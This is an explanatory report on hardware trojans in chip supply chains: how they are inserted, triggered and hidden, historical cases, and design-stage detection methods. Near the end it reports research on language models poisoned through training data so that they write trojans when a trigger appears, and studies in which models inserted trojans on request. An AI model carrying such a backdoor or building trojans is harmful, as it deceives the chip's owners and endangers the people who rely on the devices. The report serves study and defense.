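# Hardware Trojans and Trusted Fabrication of Measurement Devices

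## What is a hardware trojan, and who could put one into a chip?

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a computer chip during its design or manufacture, and it stays hidden until it acts. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, includes changes that remove or bypass circuitry as well as those that add it. Its definition requires intent, since the same change made by accident is only a fault, and stealth, since a trojan that makes the chip fail the factory's tests never reaches a customer.

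Every program has to rely on the results of the chip it runs on. Yang, Hicks and colleagues point out in *A2* that for many kinds of hardware flaw, software cannot check whether something went wrong, and that a malicious circuit can defeat security rules that the software implements correctly. The US Department of Defense first discussed the problem in public in 2005, according to Puschner, Moos and colleagues in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. Much of the worry arises because most companies that design chips do not make them.

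### Why designers use someone else's factory

The main reason is the price of a factory. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* reports an estimate by the consultancy IBS that a plant making 2-nanometer chips costs about $28 billion, $8 billion more than one for the 3-nanometer generation. The estimate is for a plant that starts 50,000 wafers a month (a wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many copies of a chip). Isaacs (2025) told the US Senate's finance committee that a typical plant contains 1,200 manufacturing tools, each costing millions of dollars. Few companies sell enough chips to keep such a plant busy with their own designs.

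Chip companies therefore share factories called foundries, which make chips from other companies' designs. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that started this line of business in 1987, made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Its share of the market among companies that only manufacture for others reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that the United States had about 37% of the world's fabrication capacity in 1990 and about 10% in 2022, and that unfinished chips often cross borders between stages of production.

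### From code to delivered chip

Suppose a company wants a small processor for a radiation meter. Its engineers first describe the chip in RTL (register-transfer level), code that specifies which values the chip stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. An employee who can edit the RTL could write a trojan into it. The company also buys finished blocks of RTL, such as a memory controller or a USB port, from vendors. It knows what each block should do but little about how it works. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) covers this case, in which the vendor is the attacker and the buyer tries to find what the vendor hid.

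Design tools then turn the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. A gate is a circuit that computes one simple logical result from its inputs. The tools pick from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made gates and storage elements that suit a particular foundry's process. One cell might output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and another might hold a single bit until the next clock tick. The densest of the four chips that Puschner and colleagues examined held 1,467,851 cells in just under a square millimeter. Nobody reads a netlist that long line by line, so the designer depends heavily on the tools. *TPAD* (2015), a scheme for preventing and detecting trojans, covers the case where a tool alters the RTL or the layout without the designer's knowledge.

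The chip also needs test circuitry, which consists of extra wires and registers that let a tester later read the chip's internal state. Outside specialists often add this circuitry, and they see the whole design when they do.

Next, software gives every cell a position and every connection a path. It produces a layout file, usually in the GDSII format, that describes every shape on every layer of the chip. Some companies do this themselves. Others send the RTL or the netlist to an outside design house, which holds the design in readable form at its own site, without supervision from the customer.

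The layout file goes to the foundry, and workers there or at a separate mask shop use it to make the masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer onto the wafer. The file gives the shapes in each layer but doesn't explain what they do. In the attack that Yang and colleagues study, a person at the foundry cannot enlarge the chip or move its cells, and has to work out from the shapes which wires are worth tampering with. A published specification of the chip makes that easier. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) says a malicious foundry could add circuitry, substitute one circuit for another, or remove something. Layouts tend to contain empty space where circuitry could be added, but the hard part is finding a gap and running a wire from it to the target. A subtler change leaves every gate and wire in place and alters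 the doping, the trace impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. Whichever change the foundry makes, the customer gets back what *T-TER* (2019) calls "a literal black box".

Machines cut the wafer into individual chips. Testers apply prepared input patterns and compare the outputs with what the design should give. Foundries often run these tests themselves, and Jain, Zhou and Guin warn in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* that a foundry that knows the patterns can design a trojan that none of them triggers. Yang and colleagues instead assume that the attacker never sees the tests. A packaging plant then seals each good chip in a case with metal contacts. The plant cannot redesign the finished circuit, but it could add something inside the case, such as an antenna. The chip then passes through distributors and equipment makers, any of whom could swap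 it for another that looks the same.

### Comparing the entry points

Sisejkovic and colleagues score these opportunities with two formulas. Effort is κ/τ, where κ measures how much an attacker must work out to understand the design, from 1 for someone who reads the RTL to 5 for someone who has only the finished device. The value of τ is 1 in a place the chip's owner trusts and 2 anywhere else. Impact is τ × δ, where δ is 2 if the attacker has direct access to the design and 1 if not.

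| Entry point | Example | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, in-house | An employee edits the RTL | 1 | 2 |
| Design, outside design house | An employee edits the RTL | 0.5 | 4 |
| Bought-in blocks | The owner builds in a vendor's rigged RTL | 1 | 1 |
| Design tools | A layout tool at the design house inserts the trojan | 1.5 | 4 |
| Fabrication | A foundry employee alters the layout | 1.5 | 4 |
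| Fabrication | A foundry employee alters the doping | 2 | 4 |
| Packaging | An employee adds an antenna | 2 | 2 |
| Distribution | An equipment maker swaps the chip | 2.5 | 2 |

The study's scores are judgments on a short scale. By definition, moving the attacker to an outside site halves the effort score and doubles the impact score, which partly explains the study's conclusion that design houses and foundries pose the greatest threat. The impact score for distribution also looks low, because a substitute chip could contain anything its maker had time to build. The ordering by effort is easier to defend, because an attacker late in the chain has to reconstruct a design that an earlier one could read.

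Each attacker in the table works alone, but Sisejkovic and colleagues suspect that an ambitious attack may be more likely to come from a group. In their example, an employee of the chip's owner reveals what the chip is for, and the design house adds a trojan that responds to a radio signal. The packaging plant supplies the antenna, and an insider at an aircraft manufacturer installs the chip in the target plane.

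Research on defenses usually assumes that some of these people could be attackers and that the rest are honest. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* trusts the design tools and does not cover foundry trojans, while *TPAD* trusts neither the tools nor the foundry. Yang and colleagues assume that everyone is honest until the layout file goes to the foundry. When a paper reports that a method detects trojans, the result applies to the attackers considered in that paper and may not hold for others.

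### Trigger and payload

Most trojans have two parts. The trigger stays inactive until a rare condition occurs, and the payload then does the harm.

The simplest trigger is one gate that outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. If it has n inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, it fires on one combination in 2ⁿ. With 64 inputs, a tester trying a billion combinations a second would need about 585 years to try them all. An attacker can make the trigger even less likely to fire by choosing input wires that seldom change value. Jain and colleagues call this kind of trigger combinational, because it depends only on the values present at one moment. A sequential trigger adds memory, such as a counter, and fires once the rare condition has occurred a certain number of times, or a certain time after it first occurs. An analog trigger uses a continuous physical quantity such as charge, voltage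 or temperature. Triggers can also respond to something outside the chip, such as a radio signal or a sensor value. Some trojans have no trigger and act continuously.

The payload determines what the attacker gains, and four effects cover most cases:

- Leaking data. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) describes a circuit that, on one rare input, connects sensitive data to an output of the chip.
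- Granting access. The trojan that Yang and colleagues built changes the single bit that separates an ordinary program from one with full control of the processor.
- Falsifying output. The chip returns a wrong value and gives no sign of an error.
- Failing on command. Sisejkovic and colleagues imagine a processor in a radar's control unit that stops executing instructions once a particular sequence of them arrives.

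Other papers classify trojans differently. *TrojanLoC* (2025) has a broad class for changed function, which would include both false output and unauthorized access, and a separate class for degraded performance. *TPAD* lists some changes that belong in the second class, such as extra electrical load that slows a signal or an alteration that makes transistors age faster.

### Hiding from tests and hiding from inspection

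Testers can look for a trojan by running the chip and checking for wrong answers. They can also look for physical evidence, either in images of the circuit or in a side channel, which is a physical trace of the chip's activity such as its power use, timing, heat or radiation. An extra circuit draws a little current and may slow the signals around it. But no two chips leave a factory alike, so a slightly high power reading means little by itself. Investigators therefore compare the suspect chip with a golden chip, which is a chip known to be clean, or with a simulation. Golden chips are hard to get. If someone altered the masks, every chip made with them carries the same trojan, so comparing those chips with each other won't reveal it.

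Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off for the attacker. A more complex trigger is less likely to fire during testing, but it affects the surrounding circuit more and gives inspectors more to find. A conventional counter trigger takes hundreds of gates. A doping change adds no gates or wires, but it can only convert existing circuits, which makes a sophisticated trigger difficult to build. Without one, the trojan is more likely to show up in ordinary tests. As long as this trade-off holds, a defender who uses both testing and inspection has a fair chance of finding the trojan. Yang and colleagues designed their own trojan, A2, to avoid the trade-off. Its trigger collects charge on a capacitor inside a single added gate.

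### The parts of a measuring instrument

Most electronic measuring instruments share a basic design. A sensor turns the quantity of interest, such as temperature or radiation, into a small electrical signal, which an amplifier strengthens. An analog-to-digital converter samples the voltage and turns each sample into a number. A processor corrects the numbers with stored calibration data and converts them into units such as degrees or counts per second for a display or data link. Most of these parts are chips or contain them, and each chip has a supply chain like the one above. False output is the most worrying effect of a trojan in such an instrument, because an instrument that reads slightly low stays in service, while a dead one gets repaired. The measured quantity could itself be the trigger, since Sisejkovic and colleagues list sensor values among the possible trigger conditions. A radiation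 meter with such a trojan might read correctly whenever someone checked it against a weak test source, and misreport only a strong one.

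## Have rigged chips been found outside the laboratory?

Investigators have found hidden circuits and hidden access in equipment that had been in use for years, but none of the best-known cases shows a foundry secretly altering a customer's chip. The evidence is strongest for two Cold War spying operations that rigged whole machines. There is also solid evidence that several chips had access their makers did not document, though people dispute its purpose. The evidence is weakest for the most famous claim, that Chinese agents added chips to American servers.

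### Bugged typewriters in Moscow

From 1976 to 1984 the US embassy in Moscow used IBM Selectric typewriters that contained Soviet bugs. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history written for the National Security Agency (NSA), describes the case. An ally had found a bug in equipment at its own embassy, and NSA analysts examined it in August 1983. Crypto Museum identifies the ally as France and the equipment as a teleprinter. Making such a bug took a modern factory, so the analysts assumed there were more bugs. President Reagan approved a search, Project GUNMAN, in February 1984.

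The NSA sent replacement equipment to Moscow and brought about 11 tons of the old equipment home. Some 25 people X-rayed the items and compared the pictures with known standards, much as investigators compare a suspect chip with a golden chip. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and X-rayed the whole machine. The pictures showed circuits inside a metal bar that ran the length of the typewriter and looked solid to the naked eye. The next morning, engineers argued over whether they had found a bug, since some models had memory that could explain extra circuits, but the number of circuits inside the bar persuaded them that they had.

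A Selectric prints with a ball that turns and tilts to select each character. Metal arms move the ball, in a different combination for each character. The Soviets had replaced six arms with nonmagnetic ones that carried a strong magnet in the tip. Sensors in the bar picked up the magnets' movements, and the circuits reduced each keystroke to a four-bit code. After eight keystrokes, the bug sent the codes in a short radio burst, in the same frequency band as Soviet television stations. Four bits allow only 16 codes, fewer than the letters of the alphabet, so the listeners had to infer some of the text from probabilities.

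The NSA found 16 bugged typewriters, 13 in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad. The first had arrived in October 1976, so the operation ran for almost eight years. In 1978 an American technician examined typewriters at the embassy but X-rayed only the parts that handled power, expecting any bug to draw current there, but the bugs of that period ran on batteries. Radio sweeps also failed, because the inspectors' older instruments could not detect the bugs' short radio bursts and the Soviets could switch the bugs off by remote control.

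Nobody seriously disputes that the bugs existed, and the NSA's museum has publicly displayed the metal bar. The damage is harder to establish because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not find out who had used which machine. Maneki thinks Soviet intelligence probably fitted the bugs while Soviet customs had the typewriters. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician would need half an hour to install each one.

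### The cipher company that two spy agencies owned

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines. According to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, rigged the machines from 1970 to read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought them. The National Security Archive (2020) traces the arrangement to a 1951 meeting in Washington between the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, and the American codebreaker William Friedman, which reportedly led to a "gentlemen's understanding" about the machines. The two agencies bought the company when Hagelin retired in 1970.

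The *Washington Post* investigated the story with German and Swiss broadcasters and published it 50 years after the purchase (Miller, 2020, *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*). The NSA could check its typewriters by comparing a bugged Selectric with a clean one, but comparing two Crypto AG machines would not have helped a customer if the company had designed the weakness into both. In this case the designer worked for the attackers, whereas much research on hardware trojans treats the chip's designer as the victim.

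### Hidden access in the ProASIC3

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip full of general-purpose gates that the buyer configures to act as a particular circuit. The configuration can hold valuable secrets, such as a weapon's guidance method. The chip's American designer, Actel, advertised that the configuration files "cannot be read back via JTAG or any other method". JTAG is the standard port through which engineers test and program chips.

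Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, found a way to read the files back through that port. They learned some of the port's commands from files that Actel's design software produces, and found many others by scanning. One of these required a 128-bit key. They tried to recover the key by power analysis, which infers secrets from small changes in a chip's power use, but the circuit that checked the key leaked so little that they estimated the usual equipment would need about 2,000 years. Their own, more sensitive instrument recovered the key in about a day, and the key unlocked the configuration. They later said that every ProASIC3, and every chip in three related families, had the same key. The chip had been on sale since 2005, according to eeNews Europe, so the access went publicly unnoticed for about seven years.

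Microsemi, which owned Actel by 2012, described the circuit as a test facility for use in the factory. Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, quotes the company's reply that shipped chips have the facility disabled, and that nobody can enter it on a programmed chip without the customer's passcode. The researchers answered that a customer had to set a special fuse to get that protection, that Actel did not tell customers about the fuse, and that their method could also extract the passcode.

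Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012) sets out the innocent explanation. Chip designers buy in some blocks, including a debugger. Removing the debugger from the finished chip means paying for new masks, so they leave it in and may protect its more dangerous commands with a key. Skorobogatov and Woods replied to the suggestion of a mistake by pointing to traces of the feature in Actel's design software. They concluded that Actel had deliberately included the feature as part of the chip's security scheme.

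Both accounts could be true, since a company can deliberately build in a test feature. Skorobogatov later reported in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi had confirmed the access was the factory test interface. The remaining dispute is partly about definitions. Skorobogatov and Woods call a feature a backdoor if it opens data that nobody is supposed to be able to reach, whatever its builder intended. Sisejkovic and colleagues define a hardware trojan as requiring malicious intent, and nobody has produced evidence of that here. Actel's advertising is harder to excuse. Errata Security accepted that a reader had made a strong case against it, even if the access itself was an accident.

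Many news reports blamed China because the researchers had described the chip as made there. Their paper attributes the access to Actel, and Skorobogatov says they never accused the Chinese. Errata Security thought it highly improbable that a foundry had added anything so complex. It considered a smaller change more plausible, in which the foundry re-enables a feature that the designers had disabled.

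### Hidden access in card chips

A similar case came to light in August 2024. The FM11RF08S is a chip for contactless cards, such as hotel keys, from the Chinese company Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. It appeared around 2020 as a hardened alternative to MIFARE Classic, an old and much-attacked card system from the Dutch company NXP. Teuwen, in *MIFARE Classic*, describes how an undocumented command was found through light fuzzing, which means sending a device unexpected inputs and watching how it responds. The command is protected by a key that is the same on every FM11RF08S. Anyone who knows this key and can hold a card for a few minutes can recover all the keys the card's owner set. In Teuwen's tests, this took about 17 minutes for a card with 32 different random keys and 40 seconds for one that reused some of them.

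Teuwen then tried the command on the previous model, which Fudan was selling by November 2007, and found that a different key gave similar access. Nobody had reported this for nearly 17 years, although researchers had been attacking this family of cards for most of that time. That key also worked on some cards that NXP made between about 1998 and 2001, and on an Infineon chip from Germany. Teuwen leaves open how this came about. One guess is that a test feature spread as companies licensed or copied one another's designs, which would explain the European cards more easily than a plot by the Chinese government would.

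The access is a practical risk, whatever its origin. Quarkslab, the French security company that published the research, reports finding the cards in hotels across the United States, Europe and India. It suspects that many buyers do not know Fudan made the chips.

The same argument over words arose in March 2025, after researchers at the Spanish company Tarlogic described undocumented commands in the ESP32, a cheap wireless chip from the Chinese company Espressif. According to Yicai Global, Espressif responded that these were debugging commands for testing and that Tarlogic had quickly removed the word "backdoor" from its account.

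### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on server motherboards from Supermicro, a Californian company. In a passage quoted by HSToday, Bloomberg cited two officials as saying that operatives from a Chinese army unit had inserted the chips during manufacture. Bloomberg also said that Apple and Amazon had found the chips on equipment they had bought.

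All three companies denied it. Apple wrote to Congress, and Supermicro told Reuters that it had never found a malicious chip in its hardware and that no customer had ever reported one, according to Fortune (2018). CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reported that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies, which is a weaker statement than that they had examined the servers and found nothing. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, found the attack plausible but did not believe the report. Schneier argued that if spies had planted chips on large numbers of boards, somebody would have published a photograph of one by then.

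Bloomberg's reporters returned to the subject in February 2021. Robertson and Riley (2021), in *The Long Hack*, described three incidents:

- In 2010 the US Department of Defense found thousands of its servers sending military network data to China, because of code hidden in the chips that start the machines up.
- In 2014 Intel discovered that Chinese hackers had got into its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
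- In 2015 the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip, loaded with backdoor code, that Chinese operatives had hidden in one manufacturer's equipment.

Only the third is about added hardware. The other two are attacks through software, though the first involves software stored in a chip. The article relied on more witnesses than the 2018 report. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, quotes its reference to 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials, and to an FBI investigation that began around 2012 and monitored a small group of Supermicro workers. Schneier relayed this story without repeating his earlier doubts. Tsai (2021), in *The Long Hack*, reproduces a passage in which Bloomberg says the first report "captured only part of a larger chain of events". Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, was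 unconvinced.

Bloomberg has still not produced a board that outside engineers could examine. That counts heavily against the claim about added chips, because the owner of a rigged motherboard could X-ray it. The claim could still be true, since governments sometimes keep such finds secret. The NSA told very few people about the typewriters, and the public learned of them in March 1985 only because someone talked to CBS News.

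### Why are there so few cases?

One explanation is that attackers have easier options. Changing a chip at the foundry takes a skilled insider, and a mistake could ruin a production run that cost millions. The altered chips also reach customers the attacker doesn't care about, and nobody can undo the change afterward. The known operations avoided these problems. The Soviets probably only had to open typewriters that their customs service already held, and the CIA and the BND bought the cipher machine manufacturer Crypto AG. Even in Bloomberg's account, two of the three attacks needed no new hardware. Ordinary fraud can be simpler still, as when fuel station operators rig their pumps to overcharge drivers.

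The other explanation is that hardly anyone looks for rigged chips. Skorobogatov and Woods wrote in 2012 that testing real chips for trojans had been infeasible until better scanning methods arrived, because taking a chip apart completely was extremely expensive and would miss a trojan present in only a few chips of a batch. Their method was patented, so they had a commercial interest in saying this, but the other cases also support the explanation. Journalists exposed Crypto AG, and the NSA searched the embassy's equipment because an ally had warned it, after US government inspectors had missed the bugs for years. The technician who found the first bug attributed the find to luck.

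These devices were also easier to find than a good trojan would be. An X-ray showed the typewriter bug, and the ProASIC3 and the Fudan cards responded to their hidden commands when researchers tried them. A trojan that waits for a rare trigger would not respond to such a search. Hidden access through a simple command can go unreported for 17 years, so the lack of reports about better-hidden circuits is weak evidence that they don't exist.

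A small search that finds no trojans is weak evidence that none exist. Suppose a fraction p of chip designs contain a trojan, and inspectors examine n designs chosen at random with a method that never misses. The chance that they find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is just under 5% if p is 3% and n is 100. Finding nothing in 100 designs would therefore rule out only rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. For a foundry that makes as many products as TSMC did in 2025, 3% is about 380 products. If the method caught only half of the trojans, the limit would rise to about 6%.

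Nothing suggests that the true rate is anywhere near that high, and the availability of easier attacks is a good reason to think it is very low for ordinary commercial chips. But how easy those attacks are depends on the target. An office server has an internet connection, frequent software updates and many people with access to it, so a spy has little need to tamper with its chips during manufacture. A radiation meter that stays in a sealed case, has no network connection and runs a short program that everyone has read offers fewer ways in. Closing off the easier routes makes the chip a more attractive target.

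## Can a design be shown clean before the chip is made?

A radiation meter's chip starts as text, and until its owner sends the layout file to a foundry, engineers can read the RTL, simulate it, prove facts about it and remove a trojan by editing the design. At this stage, a trojan could come from the design tools or from anyone who handles the design before the foundry does. Several kinds of check can detect one, but each relies on something the owner has to supply or trust, such as a clean original, a complete list of rules or a tool that hasn't been tampered with.

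### Logic that tests never use

Designers test RTL in simulation, and their software records which parts of the code ran. A well-made trigger does not activate during these tests, so the parts that never ran are suspect. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe detectors that work out which inputs would activate each suspect part, apply those inputs and check for large changes in the output. Such methods found more than 90% of the trojans in one benchmark set.

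Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Design for Assurance*, tried a related search on a circuit for AES, a standard encryption method. A trojan in the circuit leaks the key when one particular message out of 2¹²⁸ possible ones arrives. They converted the circuit into lookup tables, the building blocks of many FPGAs. Each table stores an output for every combination of its inputs, so a table with six inputs has 64 entries. They scored each table by its entropy:

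H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of entries equal to 1. A table with equal numbers of 0s and 1s scores 1. A table with a single 1 among 64 entries scores about 0.12, and its output will seldom change. In the infected circuit, 17 tables stood out with extremely low scores. The output of one never changed in 20,000 random tests.

This kind of search produces false alarms because trojan-free circuits also contain logic that rarely runs, such as error handling. It can also miss a trojan whose trigger depends on several signals that each switch normally. Hu and colleagues therefore look for combinations of inputs that never occur, as well as outputs that never change. They admit that only intent separates a trojan from a design flaw that tests rarely reach, but the owner would want to know about either.

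### Comparing versions of the design

Equivalence checking can prove that two versions of a design behave identically. The software feeds the same inputs to both and adds a gate that outputs 1 if their results differ. A solver looks for an input that makes this gate output 1. If it proves there is none, the versions agree on every input, including a single input among 2¹²⁸ that testing would almost certainly miss. For circuits with memory, the software usually pairs the registers in the two versions and checks whether both registers in each pair would store the same value next.

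Companies commonly run this check after their design tools turn RTL into a netlist. Sisejkovic and colleagues found both commercial and open-source software for comparing RTL with a netlist, but only commercial software for comparing a netlist with a layout file. They found research papers on comparing the original specification with the RTL, but no available tools. In practice, the comparisons therefore start at the RTL. If an employee or a vendor wrote a trojan into the RTL, the design tools copy it into the netlist and the two versions match.

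The check can also miss a trojan where the RTL leaves behavior undefined. For example, a meter with three modes might store the current mode in two bits. Two bits can hold four values, so one value matches no mode, and the RTL may not specify what the chip should do with it. Tools normally use this freedom to save gates, but a malicious tool could use it to insert a trojan. The checker could still pass the netlist because it contradicts nothing in the RTL.

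Sisejkovic and colleagues recommend defining a circuit's behavior in every possible internal state. Hu and colleagues point out that even a fully specified circuit has combinations of internal signals that never occur in normal operation, and that researchers have built trojans around these combinations. Hu and colleagues report that their lookup-table method detected recent trojans of this type.

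### What a proof covers

Equivalence checking needs a clean original, which the buyer of a vendor's block doesn't have. The buyer can instead prove that the block obeys certain rules. An engineer writes each rule as an assertion, a precise statement that must always hold. A program called a model checker then tries either to prove that no sequence of inputs can break the assertion or to find one that does.

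Suppose the meter's chip receives a count c between 0 and 255 and should display a reading r equal to c. An alarm should sound at 150 or above. The engineers write two assertions:

- r is never greater than 255.
- The alarm is on exactly when r is at least 150.

Now suppose a trojan subtracts 120 from every count of 200 or more. A count of 255 appears as 135, and the alarm stays off. The model checker correctly proves both assertions, because the reading stays in range and the alarm follows the reading. Neither assertion requires the reading r to equal the count c. If the engineers add an assertion that does, the checker finds a counterexample, such as c = 200 and r = 80.

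Even the longer list would not cover a circuit that leaks the readings through the timing of the display, or a rigged analog-to-digital converter that supplies a false c. Engineers would be unlikely to forget to require r = c for such a simple meter. In a real instrument, though, the correct reading may depend on calibration data, temperature and earlier measurements, and specifying it fully can be almost as much work as designing the circuit again.

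Some rules are easier to state because they don't require a description of the trojan. Information-flow analysis can prove, for example, that a secret key never reaches an output or that untrusted data cannot change a protected value. This would not help much with the meter, because the count is supposed to affect the display. Sisejkovic and colleagues argue that attacks that stop a system from working are much harder to rule out, since there are so many ways to cause a failure and the designer would have to specify the right behavior for every small state of the system. False readings are hard to rule out for much the same reason.

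*STELLAR* (2026) uses language models to write assertions because it is difficult to turn ambiguous specifications into precise rules by hand. *CHARGE* (2026) uses language models to write security assertions from a public catalog of known weaknesses. On a chip design from a 2021 hacking contest, 89% of its assertions ran in a commercial checker without syntax errors or invalid signal names. That makes them usable, but it doesn't establish that they are correct or that the set of assertions is complete. The catalog is also unlikely to include a rule against a trojan made for one particular instrument.

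### Who checks the tools?

All of these checks run on software that someone else wrote. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained the danger in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns readable source code into the machine code a processor runs, and Thompson described one with two malicious additions. One recognizes the Unix login program and inserts a secret password. The other recognizes the compiler's own source code and inserts both additions into the new compiler.

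The attacker can then delete the additions from the source. Anyone who reads the source finds nothing wrong, but every compiler the rigged one builds from it has the backdoor. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

David A. Wheeler answered with a test called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, and its maker says that A came from compiling the source code S with A itself. The test needs a second compiler, T:

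1. Compile S with T. The result, X, has different machine code from A but should behave the way S specifies.
2. Compile S with X to get Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A is clean, X and A do the same job, so they produce identical output from S, and Y matches A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, Y lacks it and the files differ. The test works only if T does not contain the same backdoor, or any other that affects how it compiles S. T can be slow and have unrelated faults. The compilers must also always produce the same output from the same input. A match proves only that A corresponds to S, so somebody still has to read S to check it for malicious code.

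Chip designers can't copy Wheeler's test exactly. Two untampered tools will usually turn the same RTL into different netlists, because there are many ways to build a circuit from gates. An equivalence checker can replace the bit-by-bit comparison, but the checker must not have been tampered with either. Synopsys and Cadence sell both design tools and checkers, so a cautious owner would buy the tool and the checker from different companies, or run several checkers. Like Wheeler's test, this works only if the tools do not all share a malicious change.

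### AI as a design tool

AI systems now do part of this work. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all offer AI agents for chip design, but *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that older tools still check the agents' output. Synopsys has seven specialized agents and plans to make them generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026).

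Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), which also assesses which chip-design startups have the best prospects, reports that AI is cutting design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year. Its main example is Jalapeño, a chip from OpenAI and Broadcom whose design was ready for the foundry in about nine months, though we can't tell from the schedule how much of the work the AI did.

Agents do much worse when they have to produce a whole design themselves. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 24 digital and nine analog tasks that ran from a specification to a finished layout. Only 25.0% of the digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones met the requirements. The agents struggled to handle the effects of one design stage on another and to repair faults even after a diagnosis. Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents released another test in October 2026. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Fable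 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. For now, AI systems speed up a process in which people and conventional tools still do the checking.

A language model that writes RTL can also insert trojans, much as Thompson's compiler inserted a backdoor. Someone who can plant examples in the model's training data can teach it to write a trojan whenever a request contains a certain trigger. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 89% of the time on average in tests on three models, and that its defense cut the rate to under 2%. The defense assumes that the trigger is in wording that doesn't describe what the circuit should do, so the result covers only those attacks. *RTLGuard* (2026) offers a defense for a buyer who has the model and a little data but no access to the training process.

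Wheeler's test has no practical counterpart for these models, because nobody can recompile a model from readable source and expect an identical copy. The owner can still examine the RTL that the model writes, just as they would examine RTL from an untrusted employee.

### Trojans that language models write

Language models can also insert trojans on request. *Unleashing GHOST* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 on an AES circuit, a serial port and a memory controller. Each model tried to add three trojans to each design, one to change its function, one to leak data and one to disable it. An attempt succeeded if the design otherwise worked normally and the trojan fired when triggered and survived conversion to a netlist. GPT-4 succeeded in eight of nine attempts, Gemini in five and Llama in one. A typical attempt took a second or two.

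The researchers then ran a machine-learning detector on the results. The 2024 preprint reports that all the working trojans evaded it. The journal version, *Unleashing GHOST* (2025), limits the claim to cases where the detector finished within four hours. The detector ran out of time on every AES trojan that GPT-4 generated.

Many of these trojans were not well hidden. The journal version describes the triggers of all 14 successful ones. Three use counters that would fire within about 10 milliseconds of normal operation, and three more respond to fairly common events. Another four need a signal on a dedicated input pin. Only four are triggered by events that would almost never happen by chance, and Gemini wrote three of those. GPT-4's higher success rate therefore came largely from trojans that ordinary tests or a check of the pin list could expose.

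Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrojanGYM* that the detector had also not been retrained on trojans from language models, so it failed mostly because the examples were unfamiliar. When they included such examples in the detector's training, up to 83.33% of the new trojans still escaped detection. On the hardest set, their rebuilt detector found 60%, while an earlier one had found none.

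Newer models are more reliable. *CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to put 15 trojans into five designs, including a small processor. A person chose the type of weakness and the signal to attack. All 15 trojans worked when triggered and stayed dormant through 100,000 random tests. This standard is easy to meet, since a trigger with a one-in-a-million chance of firing on each test would pass about nine times in ten. The paper also asserts that the trojans evade existing detectors but doesn't report testing them against any. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 often produced faulty logic from the same instructions, and safety restrictions on some models blocked the work entirely.

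### How good are the new detectors?

Detectors can do very well on trojans they were built to find. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) describes a program for a 2025 contest organized by the toolmaker Cadence. The task was to find ten known types of trojan in netlists without a clean version for comparison. The researchers studied the contest's labeled examples and wrote rules for the pattern of gates that each type leaves. Their program scored 2.957 out of 3 on average for infected designs and checked all 60 hidden test cases in under a minute. It also beat a machine-learning model that they trained on the same examples, but it has no rules for trojans outside the ten types.

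*TrojanLoC* uses a language model to turn RTL into lists of numbers, which a second program uses to classify the RTL as clean or infected. It achieved an F1 score of 0.99. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of trojans that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. GPT-4.1 wrote all the trojans in the training and test data, so the score doesn't show how well the detector would perform on trojans from another source.

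The mix of designs also makes the result look better than it is. About 80% of the modules in the dataset contain trojans. With that mix, a detector could raise a false alarm on about 8% of clean modules and still score 0.99. If only one in 1,000 modules had a trojan in practice, the same detector would raise about 80 false alarms for each trojan. Engineers would have to investigate them all, and might soon start ignoring the alarms.

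### Cheaper proofs

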